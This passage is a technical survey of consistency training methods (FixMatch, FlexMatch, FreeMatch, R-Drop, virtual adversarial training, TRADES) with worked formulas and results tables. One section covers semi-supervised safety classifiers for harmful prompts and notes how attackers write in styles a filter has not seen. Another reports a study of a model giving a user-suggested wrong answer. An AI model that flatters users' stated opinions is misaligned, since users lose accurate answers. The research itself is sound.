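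Ordinary training settings mattered as much as the parts specific to FixMatch. Momentum controls how much of each weight update carries over into the next, and raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the error rate to 22%. Setting weight decay, a penalty on large weights, wrong by a factor of ten could add ten percentage points or more to the error rate. Such settings are hard to tune with 250 labels, because Oliver and colleagues calculate that measuring an error rate to within one point with 95% confidence takes nearly 20,000 labeled examples. It helps that nearly the same settings worked on four datasets, although ImageNet needed a threshold of 0.7 and a λ of 10.

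### Confirmation bias and collapse

Training on a wrong pseudo-label makes the network more confident in its mistake, so the next pseudo-label is harder to correct, a process called confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) studied it in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, using a method with no consistency loss. The target for each unlabeled image was the network's own prediction from the previous epoch, with no threshold. They found that the network's certainty in its wrong predictions rose sharply during training.

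With 500 labels on CIFAR-10, the error rate was 52.4%. It fell to 32.1% with mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images and matching blends of their labels. Requiring at least 16 labeled images in every batch of 100 reduced it further, to 13.7%. Without that minimum, a batch contained about one labeled image on average, too few to counter the wrong pseudo-labels. Raising the minimum to 64 increased the error rate to 19.4%.

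Arazo and colleagues also had to prevent collapse, because early in training the network tended to predict the same class for everything. Their loss included one term that rewarded confident predictions and another that penalized uneven use of the classes. With weights of 2 for confidence and 0.1 for balance, the error rate was 84%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. Raising the balance weight to 2 reduced the error rate to 23%.

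A formula that Berthelot and colleagues take from a 1992 paper by Bridle and colleagues explains why both terms are needed. The mutual information between a classifier's inputs and outputs, which measures how much the output depends on the input, is

I = H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction)

where H is entropy. Consider ten equally common classes. A network that confidently labels every image "horse" scores 0 − 0 = 0. One that gives every class 10% for every image scores 2.30 − 2.30 = 0. A network that makes confident predictions and uses all ten classes equally scores 2.30 − 0 = 2.30. All three could have a consistency loss of zero, so mutual information detects a collapse that the consistency loss misses. It can't detect errors, however: a network that swaps "horse" and "deer" throughout gets the full 2.30.

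ReMixMatch encourages balance by correcting the targets, a step called distribution alignment. It multiplies each class's predicted probability by

(share of the class among the labeled examples) / (average probability the network has recently given the class on unlabeled data)

and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose horses and deer are equally common, but the network's recent predictions average 80% horse and 20% deer. A new prediction of 60% horse and 40% deer becomes 0.6 × 0.5/0.8 = 0.375 for horse and 0.4 × 0.5/0.2 = 1 for deer, or 27% and 73% after rescaling. The correction has changed the target from horse to deer.

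Sohn and colleagues found that distribution alignment explained most of ReMixMatch's advantage on CIFAR-100. Adding it to FixMatch reduced the error rate with 400 labels from 50.0% to 40.1%, below ReMixMatch's 44.3%. On ImageNet with 1% of the labels, FixMatch did not train well without it. Distribution alignment relies on a good estimate of how common each class is. This is easy to get for a benchmark with classes of equal size, but nobody knows in advance what share of user requests a chatbot should refuse.

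### Thresholds that change during training

A fixed threshold of 0.95 can leave much of the unlabeled data unused. Chen, Tan and colleagues (2023) found in *Boosting Semi-Supervised Learning by Exploiting All Unlabeled Data* that, on CIFAR-100 with 10,000 labels, FixMatch used about 58% of the unlabeled images after 200,000 steps and only 84% at the end. The skipped images are the ones that are hard for the network to classify, so the classes that most need training may get the least.

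Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *FlexMatch*, lower the threshold for such classes. They count how many unlabeled images the network has assigned to each class with at least 95% confidence and divide by the count for the best-learned class. If the resulting ratio is r, the threshold for the class is

0.95 × r / (2 − r)

If 4,000 images pass as horses, the most of any class, and 2,000 pass as deer, r is 0.5 for deer and the deer threshold is 0.32. The horse threshold stays at 0.95. A warm-up keeps all thresholds low at first, while most images have yet to pass.

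On CIFAR-100 with 400 labels, FlexMatch reduced the error rate from 46.4% to 39.9%. On CIFAR-10, it reduced the rate from 7.5% to 5.0% with 40 labels but did not help with 250. On the house numbers with 1,000 labels, it raised the rate from 2.0% to 6.7%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the uneven frequencies of the digits. A rare digit can never match the count of a common one, so its threshold stays low even after the network has learned it, and wrong pseudo-labels keep getting through. FlexMatch, like distribution alignment, can treat a class as under-predicted when it is only rare.

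Wang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *FreeMatch*, argue that the threshold should also rise as the network grows more confident. They illustrate this with two equally common classes, each with a normal distribution along a single axis x. If the midpoint between the classes is at zero, the network's confidence in the right-hand class is

s(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βx))

where β grows during training. The boundary between the classes is at zero throughout, already the best place for a linear boundary. Rearranging the formula shows that an example passes the threshold τ only if it lies farther from zero than (1/β) × log(τ/(1 − τ)), which for τ = 0.95 is 2.94/β.

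Suppose the classes are centered at −1 and +1, with a standard deviation of 1. When β is 1, an example has to be at least 2.94 from the boundary to pass the threshold, so only about 3% pass, and 0.2% of those get the wrong pseudo-label. When β reaches 3, the required distance is 0.98, so 53% pass, and about 4.5% of those are wrong. The network has become more confident without becoming more accurate, so the same threshold is too strict early on and more permissive later.

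FreeMatch therefore sets the threshold to a running average of the network's confidence on unlabeled data, starting at chance level, and lowers it for classes the network predicts less often. FreeMatch also adds a term that encourages varied predictions, which *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes as a way to prevent class collapse early in training. Wang and colleagues report that FreeMatch's error rate was 5.8 points lower than FlexMatch's on CIFAR-10 with one label per class, but only 1.3 points lower on ImageNet with 100 labels per class. Adapting the threshold seems to matter most when labels are very scarce.

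### Unlabeled data from the wrong classes

In benchmarks made by discarding labels, every unlabeled image belongs to one of the classes the network is learning, but unlabeled data collected in practice may include other classes. Oliver and colleagues tested the effect of this mismatch by training networks to recognize the six animal classes in CIFAR-10, with 400 labels per class. They drew the unlabeled images from four classes and varied how many of those four were among the six animal classes. When the overlap was low, adding the unlabeled images could give worse results than using none.

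A classifier whose six classes are all animals has to divide its probability among them even when the image shows a truck. If training pushes it to make a confident and consistent prediction, it learns to classify trucks as one of the animals, such as frogs.

Oliver and colleagues tested methods older than FixMatch and did not retune them for this experiment. Retuning might have narrowed the gap. Later results suggest that some contamination is tolerable. STL-10 has ten labeled classes and 100,000 unlabeled images, some of which show other objects. With 1,000 labels, FixMatch reduced the error rate on STL-10 from 19.9% to 5.2%. *AuxMix* (2022) also reports improved results with unrelated unlabeled images, including bird photographs and pure noise, using a method designed for such data. The harm probably depends on how much of the unlabeled data is irrelevant and whether the network makes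 confident predictions on it.

### Classifiers for unsafe prompts and responses

Labeling examples for classifiers that flag harmful prompts and responses is slow and partly subjective. Dinută and colleagues tested FixMatch and two methods that build on it, MarginMatch and MultiMatch. MarginMatch adds a filter that drops pseudo-labels the network has not predicted consistently over past epochs. MultiMatch combines that filter with FreeMatch's adaptive thresholds and three classifier outputs that check one another's pseudo-labels.

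The training data came from WildGuardMix, which includes many disguised harmful requests. It provided 77,013 prompts and, for the response task, 34,038 prompt-response pairs. Dinută and colleagues kept 200 or 2,000 labels, half of them for harmful texts, and treated the rest as unlabeled. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained model with 180 million parameters, and averaged the results over three random choices of labeled examples.

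Back-translation went through Russian, German, French or Romanian. Two small language models without safety training wrote the paraphrases, and also replaced potentially harmful words with alternatives that kept the same intent. On prompts from WildGuard itself, training on 200 labels alone gave an F1 score of 0.748. With the same 200 labels, FixMatch scored 0.746 using back-translation and 0.783 using the paraphrases.

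The next table gives F1 scores with 2,000 labels. OAIMod, Aegis 2.0 and XSTest are collections that played no part in training.

| Test set | Labels alone | FixMatch, back-translation | FixMatch, rewrites | MultiMatch, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts, WildGuard | 0.828 | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.856 |
| Prompts, OAIMod | 0.659 | 0.628 | 0.595 | 0.585 |
| Prompts, Aegis 2.0 | 0.769 | 0.749 | 0.776 | 0.776 |
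| Responses, WildGuard | 0.689 | 0.693 | 0.700 | 0.704 |
| Responses, XSTest | 0.641 | 0.550 | 0.595 | 0.672 |
| Responses, Aegis 2.0 | 0.632 | 0.621 | 0.636 | 0.683 |

On WildGuard's own test prompts, adding unlabeled data closed about two thirds of the gap between training on 2,000 labels and training on the full set, which scored 0.870. Results on the four other test collections were much less consistent. FixMatch with back-translation did worse than labels alone on all four. The rewrites helped on Aegis 2.0, but on OAIMod every semi-supervised method did worse than labels alone, whichever augmentation it used.

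Dinută and colleagues suggest that their model may be too small to generalize well and that the unlabeled texts should come from more varied sources, since all of theirs came from WildGuard. Training the classifier to label thousands of WildGuard prompts the same way as their paraphrases can make it better at recognizing harm in WildGuard's style but not in other styles. That is a serious weakness for a safety filter, because the people trying to get past it will not write in the style of its training data.

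## R-Drop and consistency without unlabeled data

FixMatch and the methods built on it train on altered copies of unlabeled inputs. *R-Drop* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses only labeled data and leaves the input unchanged. It runs each example through a network twice, with different units switched off each time, and penalizes the difference between the two outputs.

### Dropout as the perturbation

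Dropout replaces each unit's output h during training with

h′ = ξh / p

where ξ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Dividing by p keeps the average of h′ equal to h. With a dropout rate of 0.3, p is 0.7, so a unit whose output is 1 contributes 1.43 in 70% of passes and nothing in the rest. Each random draw picks out a smaller sub-network. After training, dropout is normally off, so the full network makes the predictions even though the training loss only ever measured sub-networks. Liang and colleagues designed R-Drop to reduce this mismatch by making the sub-networks agree.

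For an input x with label y, let P₁ and P₂ be the predictions from the two passes. The loss is

L = −log P₁(y | x) − log P₂(y | x) + (α/2) × [KL(P₁ ‖ P₂) + KL(P₂ ‖ P₁)]

where α sets the weight of agreement. Suppose one pass gives a photograph of a horse 90% horse and 10% deer, and the other gives 60% and 40%. The two label terms are 0.11 and 0.51. The KL divergences are 0.23 and 0.31, as calculated earlier, with an average of 0.27. With α at 5, the total is 0.62 + 1.34 = 1.96.

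In R-Drop, neither pass is the teacher, and the gradient changes both predictions. The Π-model also lacked a stop-gradient, and it could get stuck in a useless solution because agreement was the only training signal for most of its images. R-Drop applies its consistency term only to examples with true labels. A network that gives all ten classes 10% for every image has a KL term of zero, but its label terms add up to 4.61 per example. The loss reaches zero only when both passes are certain of the correct class. R-Drop therefore needs no confidence threshold or balancing term, but it is a supervised method because it needs a label for every input.

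For a one-layer model, Liang and colleagues prove that the gap between the full network's loss and the average sub-network's loss is at most c√ε, where ε is a limit on the average KL divergence between sub-networks and c is a constant. Reducing ε to a quarter therefore halves the bound. The proof doesn't cover deep networks, so the evidence for R-Drop there comes from experiments.

### Experiments and ablations

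The table shows the main results. BLEU and ROUGE-1 measure overlap with translations and summaries written by people. GLUE is a collection of language understanding tasks, eight of which are included here. Lower perplexity means a model is better at predicting the next word. For all other metrics, higher is better.

| Task and measure | Model | Standard training | R-Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, eight small datasets (BLEU) | Transformer | 32.44 | 34.68 |
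| English to German, 4.5 million pairs (BLEU) | Transformer | 29.12 | 30.91 |
| English to French, 36 million pairs (BLEU) | Transformer | 42.69 | 43.95 |
| GLUE (average score) | BERT-base, pretrained | 82.85 | 84.06 |
| GLUE (average score) | RoBERTa-large, pretrained | 88.93 | 89.73 |
| News summarization (ROUGE-1) | BART, pretrained | 44.16 | 44.51 |
| Wikipedia text (perplexity) | Transformer | 26.62 | 24.94 |
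| CIFAR-100 (accuracy, %) | ViT-B/16, pretrained | 92.64 | 93.29 |
| ImageNet (accuracy, %) | ViT-B/16, pretrained | 83.97 | 84.38 |

R-Drop helped everywhere, but the pretrained models gained less than the translation models trained from scratch. The GLUE gains may be slightly inflated, because Liang and colleagues chose α separately for each task from three values and reported scores on the development sets, which researchers normally use for tuning. On MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, BERT's accuracy was 84.5% with α at 0.5 and 83.4% with α at 1, a difference nearly as large as the average gain.

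The ablations used German-to-English translation.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Standard | 34.64 |
| Standard, twice as many sentences per step | 34.93 |
| Two passes, no KL term | 34.93 |
| R-Drop, α = 1 | 36.05 |
| R-Drop, α = 3 | 36.85 |
| R-Drop, α = 5 (the setting used for translation) | 37.25 |
| R-Drop, α = 7 | 37.20 |
| R-Drop, α = 10 | 36.95 |
| R-Drop, three passes | 37.30 |
| R-Drop, dropout rate 0.5 in both passes | 36.48 |

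The KL term accounts for 2.3 of the 2.6 points gained, and a third pass adds almost nothing. Liang and colleagues also tried every pair of dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.5. A rate of 0.3 in both passes worked best, and results stayed strong when both rates were between 0.3 and 0.5. The passes can be equally hard in R-Drop because the label supplies the target. FixMatch collapsed when both of its copies were equally easy because it depended on one copy to supply a target for the other.

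R-Drop runs about twice as many examples through the network per step as standard training with an ordinary batch, and it also needs more steps. Liang and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, at 10 milliseconds per step compared with 9, but the 9 milliseconds is for standard training with a doubled batch. When they halved R-Drop's batch to make the computation per step comparable, it trailed standard training after an hour (33.61 to 34.18), led after 90 minutes (34.91 to 34.54) and reached 36.39 after five hours. The extra training does improve the score, and one model trained with full-batch R-Drop beat the combined predictions of six separately trained standard models, which scored 36.92.

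### R-Drop in recent language models

R-Drop needs dropout, which developers of large language models have mostly stopped using. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, explain that pretraining usually passes through the data only once, which leaves little overfitting to prevent. They pretrained BERT and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters, and found that all did best without dropout. *Dropout-GRPO* (2026) gives Qwen2.5 as an example of a current model family trained at scales where developers often disable dropout. Fine-tuning, by contrast, often repeats a small dataset, and Liu and colleagues turned dropout back on for it.

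Recent fine-tuning work has used R-Drop style losses, with modest results. In *CD-LoRA*, Zha, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied such a loss to LoRA, which freezes a model's weights and trains small added matrices. They ran each input through the added matrices with two dropout masks and penalized the symmetric KL divergence between the resulting outputs. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 83.9% accuracy on 12 tasks, compared with 83.4% for the strongest of the simpler LoRA methods they tested. They attribute the gain to reduced curvature in the first added matrix's response to the dropout mask, but that response is linear in the mask and so has no curvature. If smoothing explains the gain, it must happen in the nonlinear layers that follow.

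Graehl (2026), in *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed*, fine-tuned a multilingual model to mark personal information in text. R-Drop raised the F1 score by 0.6 points in one version of the training recipe but lowered it by 0.5 in a later version, which was tested on a different test set, so the final recipe leaves it out. *AttentionDrop* (2025) includes a similar two-pass loss as an option, which doubles compute and memory. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses a KL consistency loss to reduce false answers, although agreement alone can't correct an answer that is false both times.

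### Naive augmentation without unlabeled data

R-Drop improves accuracy without any augmentation designed for the task. Lowell and colleagues doubted that Unsupervised Data Augmentation owed its success to good augmentation and plentiful unlabeled data, as its inventors had said. To test this, they replaced 30% of the words in each text with random words from the dataset's vocabulary. In some runs they also discarded the unlabeled texts and applied the consistency loss only to extra copies of the labeled ones, 20 for each original.

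They tested four classification tasks with ten labels per class, starting from pretrained BERT models. On three sets of reviews (IMDb, Yelp and Amazon), random replacement matched or beat back-translation. The fourth task was to read sentences from a medical trial and decide whether a treatment had increased, decreased or not significantly changed an outcome. On this task, back-translation with all the unlabeled data scored 7.5 F1 points below training on labels alone, perhaps because the translation models had not been trained on scientific text. Random replacement scored 6 points above training on labels alone when it used the unlabeled data, and 2.5 points above when it did not.

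On the review datasets, applying the consistency loss only to labeled texts produced between 20% of the full gain (Yelp with back-translation) and 48% (Amazon with random replacement, using 20 labeled reviews out of 3.6 million). On IMDb, the share rose from 22% to 74% when BERT was first trained to fill in missing words in the unlabeled reviews, presumably because it had already learned much of what those reviews could teach it.

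The baseline was trained without altered texts, so the labeled-only runs can't separate the effect of the consistency loss from that of ordinary augmentation. The R-Drop ablation without the KL term separates the two effects for dropout. Adding unlabeled reviews also made accuracy vary less with the choice of labeled Amazon reviews. Across five random choices, accuracy varied by 17.8 points with ordinary training and by 21.4 with random replacement on labeled texts only.

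Replacing words at random worked less well when each word had its own label. Swapping a surname for "peripheral", for example, changes that word's correct label. Lowell and colleagues tested three tagging tasks, such as marking the names of people and places in news articles. On two of them, words that BERT suggested from the context worked better than random words. On the third, which used medical abstracts, both kinds of replacement lowered F1 when combined with unlabeled data, by 3.4 points for BERT's suggestions and 6.3 for random words. The researchers suspect that inconsistent labels were the cause, since lay workers annotated the training texts and doctors annotated the test texts.

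These findings partly agree with those of Xie and colleagues, whose own test on Yelp-5 found that random word swaps produced most of the gain from back-translation. Wording may matter more for predicting Yelp-5's five ratings than for choosing between positive and negative. Both sets of results suggest that the method seldom depends on faithful paraphrases to work on reviews. They don't show that weak augmentation is enough, because replacing 30% of the words is a drastic change. The claim about augmentation quality holds up on images, where stronger augmentation made a large difference.

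### Smoothing or a taught invariance

Consistency losses can help in two ways. They can smooth the model generally, making predictions depend less on any single unit or word and so reducing overfitting. Dropout is enough for this, and the two inputs can be identical. Consistency losses can also teach a particular invariance, such as that rotating an image doesn't change which animal it shows. The two inputs must then differ in the respect the model should learn to ignore. Random word replacement falls somewhere in between, because it discourages reliance on individual words without singling out any kind of word as irrelevant.

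R-Drop's consistency term does not specifically train a model to be invariant to a user's opinion. Suppose a user asks for 2+2 and adds that they like 5. Both sub-networks receive the remark, and if both answer 5, the consistency term is zero. The label would correct the answer, but it would do so in ordinary supervised training too. If the training prompts contain no opinions, R-Drop never compares the model's answers with and without one. Smoothing might still help when the model is so undecided that a slight nudge would change its answer.

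An experiment by Chua and colleagues supports this reasoning, although it did not use R-Drop. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on its own answers to clean prompts, either with a user's suggested answer added to the training prompts (BCT) or without it (the control). They then measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the user suggested it. On question sets not used in training, the increase was 23 percentage points before fine-tuning, 16 after the control and 3 after BCT. Further training on clean prompts helped a little, but most of the improvement required including the suggested answer in the training prompts.

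Including an irrelevant feature, such as phrasing, in consistency training does not guarantee that the model will ignore new versions of it. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested PPCL, a supervised method that penalizes differences between a model's outputs on different phrasings of the same labeled task. On two Llama models, PPCL produced the closest agreement of any method on the phrasings used in training, but the advantage disappeared on new tasks and phrasings. Across methods, closer agreement correlated with steadier answers on the training phrasings (average rank correlation 0.71) but barely did on new ones (0.13). Mixing several phrasings into the training data usually worked at least as well as PPCL. Sadrieh tuned the weight of the consistency term on only one model, so better tuning might narrow the gap.

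## Adversarial consistency training

Dropout and random word replacement disturb a model at random rather than where it is weak, and most random changes to an input barely affect the prediction. Virtual adversarial training (VAT) instead finds the small change to each input that most affects the prediction, then penalizes the difference between the predictions with and without that change (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, *Virtual Adversarial Training*, 2017).

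Virtual adversarial training (VAT) extends adversarial training, which alters inputs to make a network give the wrong answer and then trains it to answer them correctly. Adversarial training needs labels to define the correct answers. VAT uses the network's current predictions as "virtual" labels, so it also works on unlabeled inputs.

### Finding the most sensitive direction

Let p(x) be the network's prediction on an input x, and let r be a list of changes, one for each number in x. VAT looks for the r that maximizes

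D(r) = KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + r))

among all r whose length (the square root of the sum of squares) is at most ε. It adds this largest value of D, averaged over labeled and unlabeled inputs, to the usual labeled loss. A stop-gradient holds the target p(x) fixed, a choice that Xie and colleagues later copied in Unsupervised Data Augmentation.

The obvious way to find r is to start at zero and follow the gradient of D. This fails because D has its minimum at zero, so the gradient there is zero. Close to the minimum, D is shaped like a bowl:

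D(r) ≈ ½ rᵀHr

where H is the matrix of second derivatives. The bowl is steepest along H's dominant eigenvector, the direction that H stretches the most. Multiplying a random vector by H again and again turns it towards this direction, a procedure called power iteration. VAT does this without ever computing H:

1. Draw a random direction d of length 1.
2. Move a tiny distance ξ along d (one millionth in the experiments) and compute the gradient of D there. Since the gradient at zero is zero, the result is approximately ξHd, which has the same direction as Hd.
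3. Rescale the result to length 1. For more accuracy, use it as the new d and repeat step 2.
4. Multiply by ε to get r, and train the network to predict p(x) on the input x + r, treating r as a constant.

One round was enough in practice. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, the error rate was 14.18% with one round, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. With one round, training takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training.

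A linear model with two classes shows why one round can suffice. Suppose its probability for "horse" is

p(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·x + b)))

where w holds the weights. The change r affects the prediction only through w·r, and the gradient of D is

(p(x + r) − p(x)) × w

This is a multiple of w whatever r is. So the first round already finds the most sensitive direction, which is the weight vector itself, unless the random starting direction happens to be perpendicular to it. Here H = p(1 − p)wwᵀ, and the penalty is approximately

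½ε² × p(1 − p) × ‖w‖²

If w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and p = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, then under the bowl approximation the prediction is most sensitive to the change (0.06, 0.08) and its opposite. Both have an approximate penalty of ½ × 0.01 × 0.09 × 25, or about 0.011, so the random starting direction determines which one VAT uses. The exact penalty is 0.013 for the change that lowers the probability of "horse" to 0.845, and 0.010 for the one that raises it to 0.937. The change (0.08, −0.06) has the same length but doesn't affect the prediction.

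The factor p(1 − p) is largest at p = 0.5, on the boundary between the classes. The penalty is therefore highest where the boundary runs through the data, so training pushes the boundary towards gaps in the data, as the cluster assumption requires. The penalty is also zero if w is zero, so only the labeled term prevents collapse.

Random noise changes the model's output much less than an adversarial perturbation of the same length. In the linear model, the average penalty for a random direction is the adversarial penalty divided by the number of input dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the average penalty is 3,072 times smaller. A larger weight on the consistency term doesn't fully make up for this. On MNIST, Miyato and colleagues tuned the weight for random noise and averaged the gradient over nine random draws, but virtual adversarial training (VAT) with its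 default weight still did better.

### Results on images

The table gives error rates in percent. The random-noise method is VAT without the power iteration, and neither method uses image augmentation here.

| Method | MNIST, 100 labels | House numbers, 1,000 labels | CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 6.81 | 8.41 | 18.56 |
| VAT | 1.36 | 6.83 | 14.87 |

With a larger network and small shifts and flips of the images, VAT had an error rate of 11.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.2% for temporal ensembling. On the house numbers it did worse, at 5.4% compared with 4.4%. Adding a term that rewards confident predictions lowered VAT's error rates to 10.6% on CIFAR-10 and 3.9% on the house numbers.

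Unsupervised Data Augmentation then beat VAT. On CIFAR-10, Xie and colleagues report error rates of 36.0% for VAT and 5.4% for their method with 250 labels, and 11.1% and 4.3% with 4,000. They attribute the difference to the noise, because VAT's changes often contain high-frequency artifacts that real images don't have, while their augmentations are mostly realistic and varied. Their method also masks and sharpens its targets, but most of the gap does seem to come from the augmentation. When they limited the augmentation to crops and flips, their error rate with 4,000 labels was 10.9%, almost the same as VAT's.

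VAT also covers only images close to the original. Rotating a photograph of a horse or changing its colors moves it a long way in pixel space while leaving the horse recognizable, but VAT encourages consistent predictions only within a small distance ε of the photograph. Raising ε doesn't solve this problem. At the value that worked best on CIFAR-10, the altered images were already almost unrecognizable, and larger values smoothed the network's predictions over images that would never occur.

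### Perturbing word embeddings

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way pixel values can, so *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* (Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, 2016) applied VAT to embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model learns for each word or token. The network could have satisfied the consistency term without becoming more stable, by making its embeddings so large that a change of length ε no longer mattered. The paper prevented this by rescaling the embeddings to a fixed average and variance.

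Miyato and colleagues started from a pretrained language model and trained it on 25,000 labeled and 50,000 unlabeled film reviews from IMDb. The error rate was 7.39% without perturbations, 6.78% with random ones and 5.91% with VAT. VAT also helped on product reviews, news topics and Wikipedia topics, but on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short excerpts from film reviews, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%. That task had fewer than 10,000 labeled excerpts and almost eight million unlabeled reviews from Amazon. They suspect that the consistency term overwhelmed the labeled one, so that training favored stable predictions over correct ones. Adding ordinary adversarial training, which uses the labels, lowered the error rate to 16.6%.

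Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, adapted the method to fine-tuning pretrained models such as BERT on labeled data. Their smoothness term is

average over examples x of max [KL(f(x̃) ‖ f(x)) + KL(f(x) ‖ f(x̃))]

where f is the model's prediction, x is the original embedding of the text, and x̃ ranges over embeddings in which no number differs from the original by more than 0.00001. One gradient step, starting from a slightly noisy copy of x, approximates the maximum. SMART also has a proximal term, which penalizes predictions for moving away from those of a running average of past models, much like Mean Teacher.

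The table gives accuracy in percent on the development sets of four GLUE tasks. MNLI has 393,000 training examples, while RTE, a similar task, has only 2,500.

| Training of BERT-base | MNLI | RTE | QNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.5 | 63.5 | 91.1 | 92.9 |
| Proximal term only | 84.8 | 70.8 | 91.3 | 92.8 |
| Smoothness term only | 85.4 | 71.2 | 91.6 | 92.9 |
| Both (SMART) | 85.6 | 71.2 | 91.7 | 93.0 |

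The largest gain, on RTE, is weak evidence that adversarial perturbations help, because the proximal term alone provides almost all of it. When data are that scarce, any restraint on fine-tuning may help. On MNLI, the smoothness term contributes most of the improvement, but the improvement is only about one point. Development-set results may also overstate the method's benefit. With the larger RoBERTa, SMART raised RTE accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% on the development set, but scored 87.9% on the hidden test set, where an ensemble of ordinary RoBERTa models scored 88.2%.

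To measure robustness, Jiang and colleagues used ANLI, a collection of sentence pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. When they trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone, SMART raised test accuracy from 51.9% to 56.9%. When they added three more collections to the training data, SMART raised it from 53.7% to 57.1%. Guessing would score about 33%. These gains are larger than those on MNLI. However, the models trained on ANLI examples, so the results are better evidence of learning from difficult examples than of resistance to a new kind of attack.

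### The cost in accuracy

A network that resists small changes may make more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divide a classifier's errors into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some change within the allowed limit. TRADES has one loss term for each error. The first is the usual cross-entropy on the labels, and the second is a consistency term that compares the prediction on the original input with the prediction on the worst altered copy.

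The next table shows how the errors on CIFAR-10 changed as the weight of the consistency term increased. Each pixel value could change by up to 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. All errors are in percent, and the boundary error is the difference between the other two.

| Weight of consistency term | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7 | 64.8 | 73.5 |
| 1 | 13.0 | 42.3 | 55.3 |
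| 2 | 14.8 | 37.0 | 51.8 |
| 5 | 18.3 | 31.1 | 49.4 |

On CIFAR-10, increasing the weight from 0.1 to 1 cut boundary error by 22.5 points and raised natural error by 4.3. Increasing it from 1 to 5 cut boundary error by only 11.2 points and raised natural error by 5.3. The trade-off depends on the task. On MNIST, the same range of weights halved the robust error, from 8.9% to 4.4%, while natural error rose only from 0.6% to 0.8%. The search for the worst change took 20 steps on CIFAR-10 and 40 on MNIST, and a better search could find more errors.

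Zhang and colleagues also trained a network with an older consistency method that adds random noise to images. It classified 94.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 0.15% after a search for the worst change to each image. TRADES, with a weight of 6, classified 84.9% of unaltered images correctly and 56.6% after a similar search. Consistency under random changes evidently gives almost no protection against someone who looks for the worst one. Adversarial training gives more protection, but it typically takes more than ten times as long as ordinary training.

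A toy example from the same paper shows an extreme case of the trade-off. Inputs lie on a line divided into strips of width ε, with alternating labels. A perfect classifier has a natural error of zero but a robust error of 100%, because every input is within ε of a strip with the other label. A collapsed classifier, which gives every input the same label, does better on this measure, with a robust error of only 50%. But moving an input into the next strip changes its correct label, so the perfect classifier is right to change its answer. Robust error wrongly counts this as a mistake because it treats every change smaller than ε as preserving the label.

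### Ignoring changes that matter

The same assumption can fail on real images. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, study inputs altered so that the correct label changes but the network's prediction does not. A simple case is a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to black or white. Rounding removes most small changes, so the classifier is very robust. But it can also make an image that people read as a 1 identical to one they read as a 4, and the classifier must then give both the same label.

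Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often robust networks miss such changes. For each of 100 MNIST test images, they used a program to find a similar training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations. The program then made the test image look more like the other digit, without changing any pixel by more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers also altered 50 images by hand under the same limit. Forty people labeled the results. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit, which happened for 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

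One of the tested networks had a mathematical proof that, for at least 87% of test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel could alter its correct prediction. On the program's images, it kept the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the original prediction even when the changed image shows a different digit.

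Ordinary networks make this mistake too, but less often. On images that people labelled differently after changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, an ordinary network agreed with the new label 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained with the same limit never did. This comparison uses only a small subset of the 100 images, but Tramèr and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a series of networks with increasing limits. Even networks trained with limits below 0.1 missed more of these label changes than an ordinary network.

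Teaching the network which changes really are irrelevant helps somewhat. When Tramèr and colleagues added small rotations and shifts to adversarial training, the networks agreed with people more often, though still less often than an undefended network. Another option is to train on examples of both failures. *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples* (2023) reports relatively high robustness to both when training uses the two kinds of example together from the start rather than one after the other. The training used human labels because the program that generated the images often mislabeled them.

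Distance in pixels doesn't measure similarity in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues show two altered photographs of a goldfinch that are equally far from the original. One has noise that is hard to see, and the other has a pineapple in place of the bird. They also prove that finding a distance that always puts inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task, because such a distance would make it possible to classify any new input by comparing it with one known example of each class.

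### From embeddings to reworded prompts

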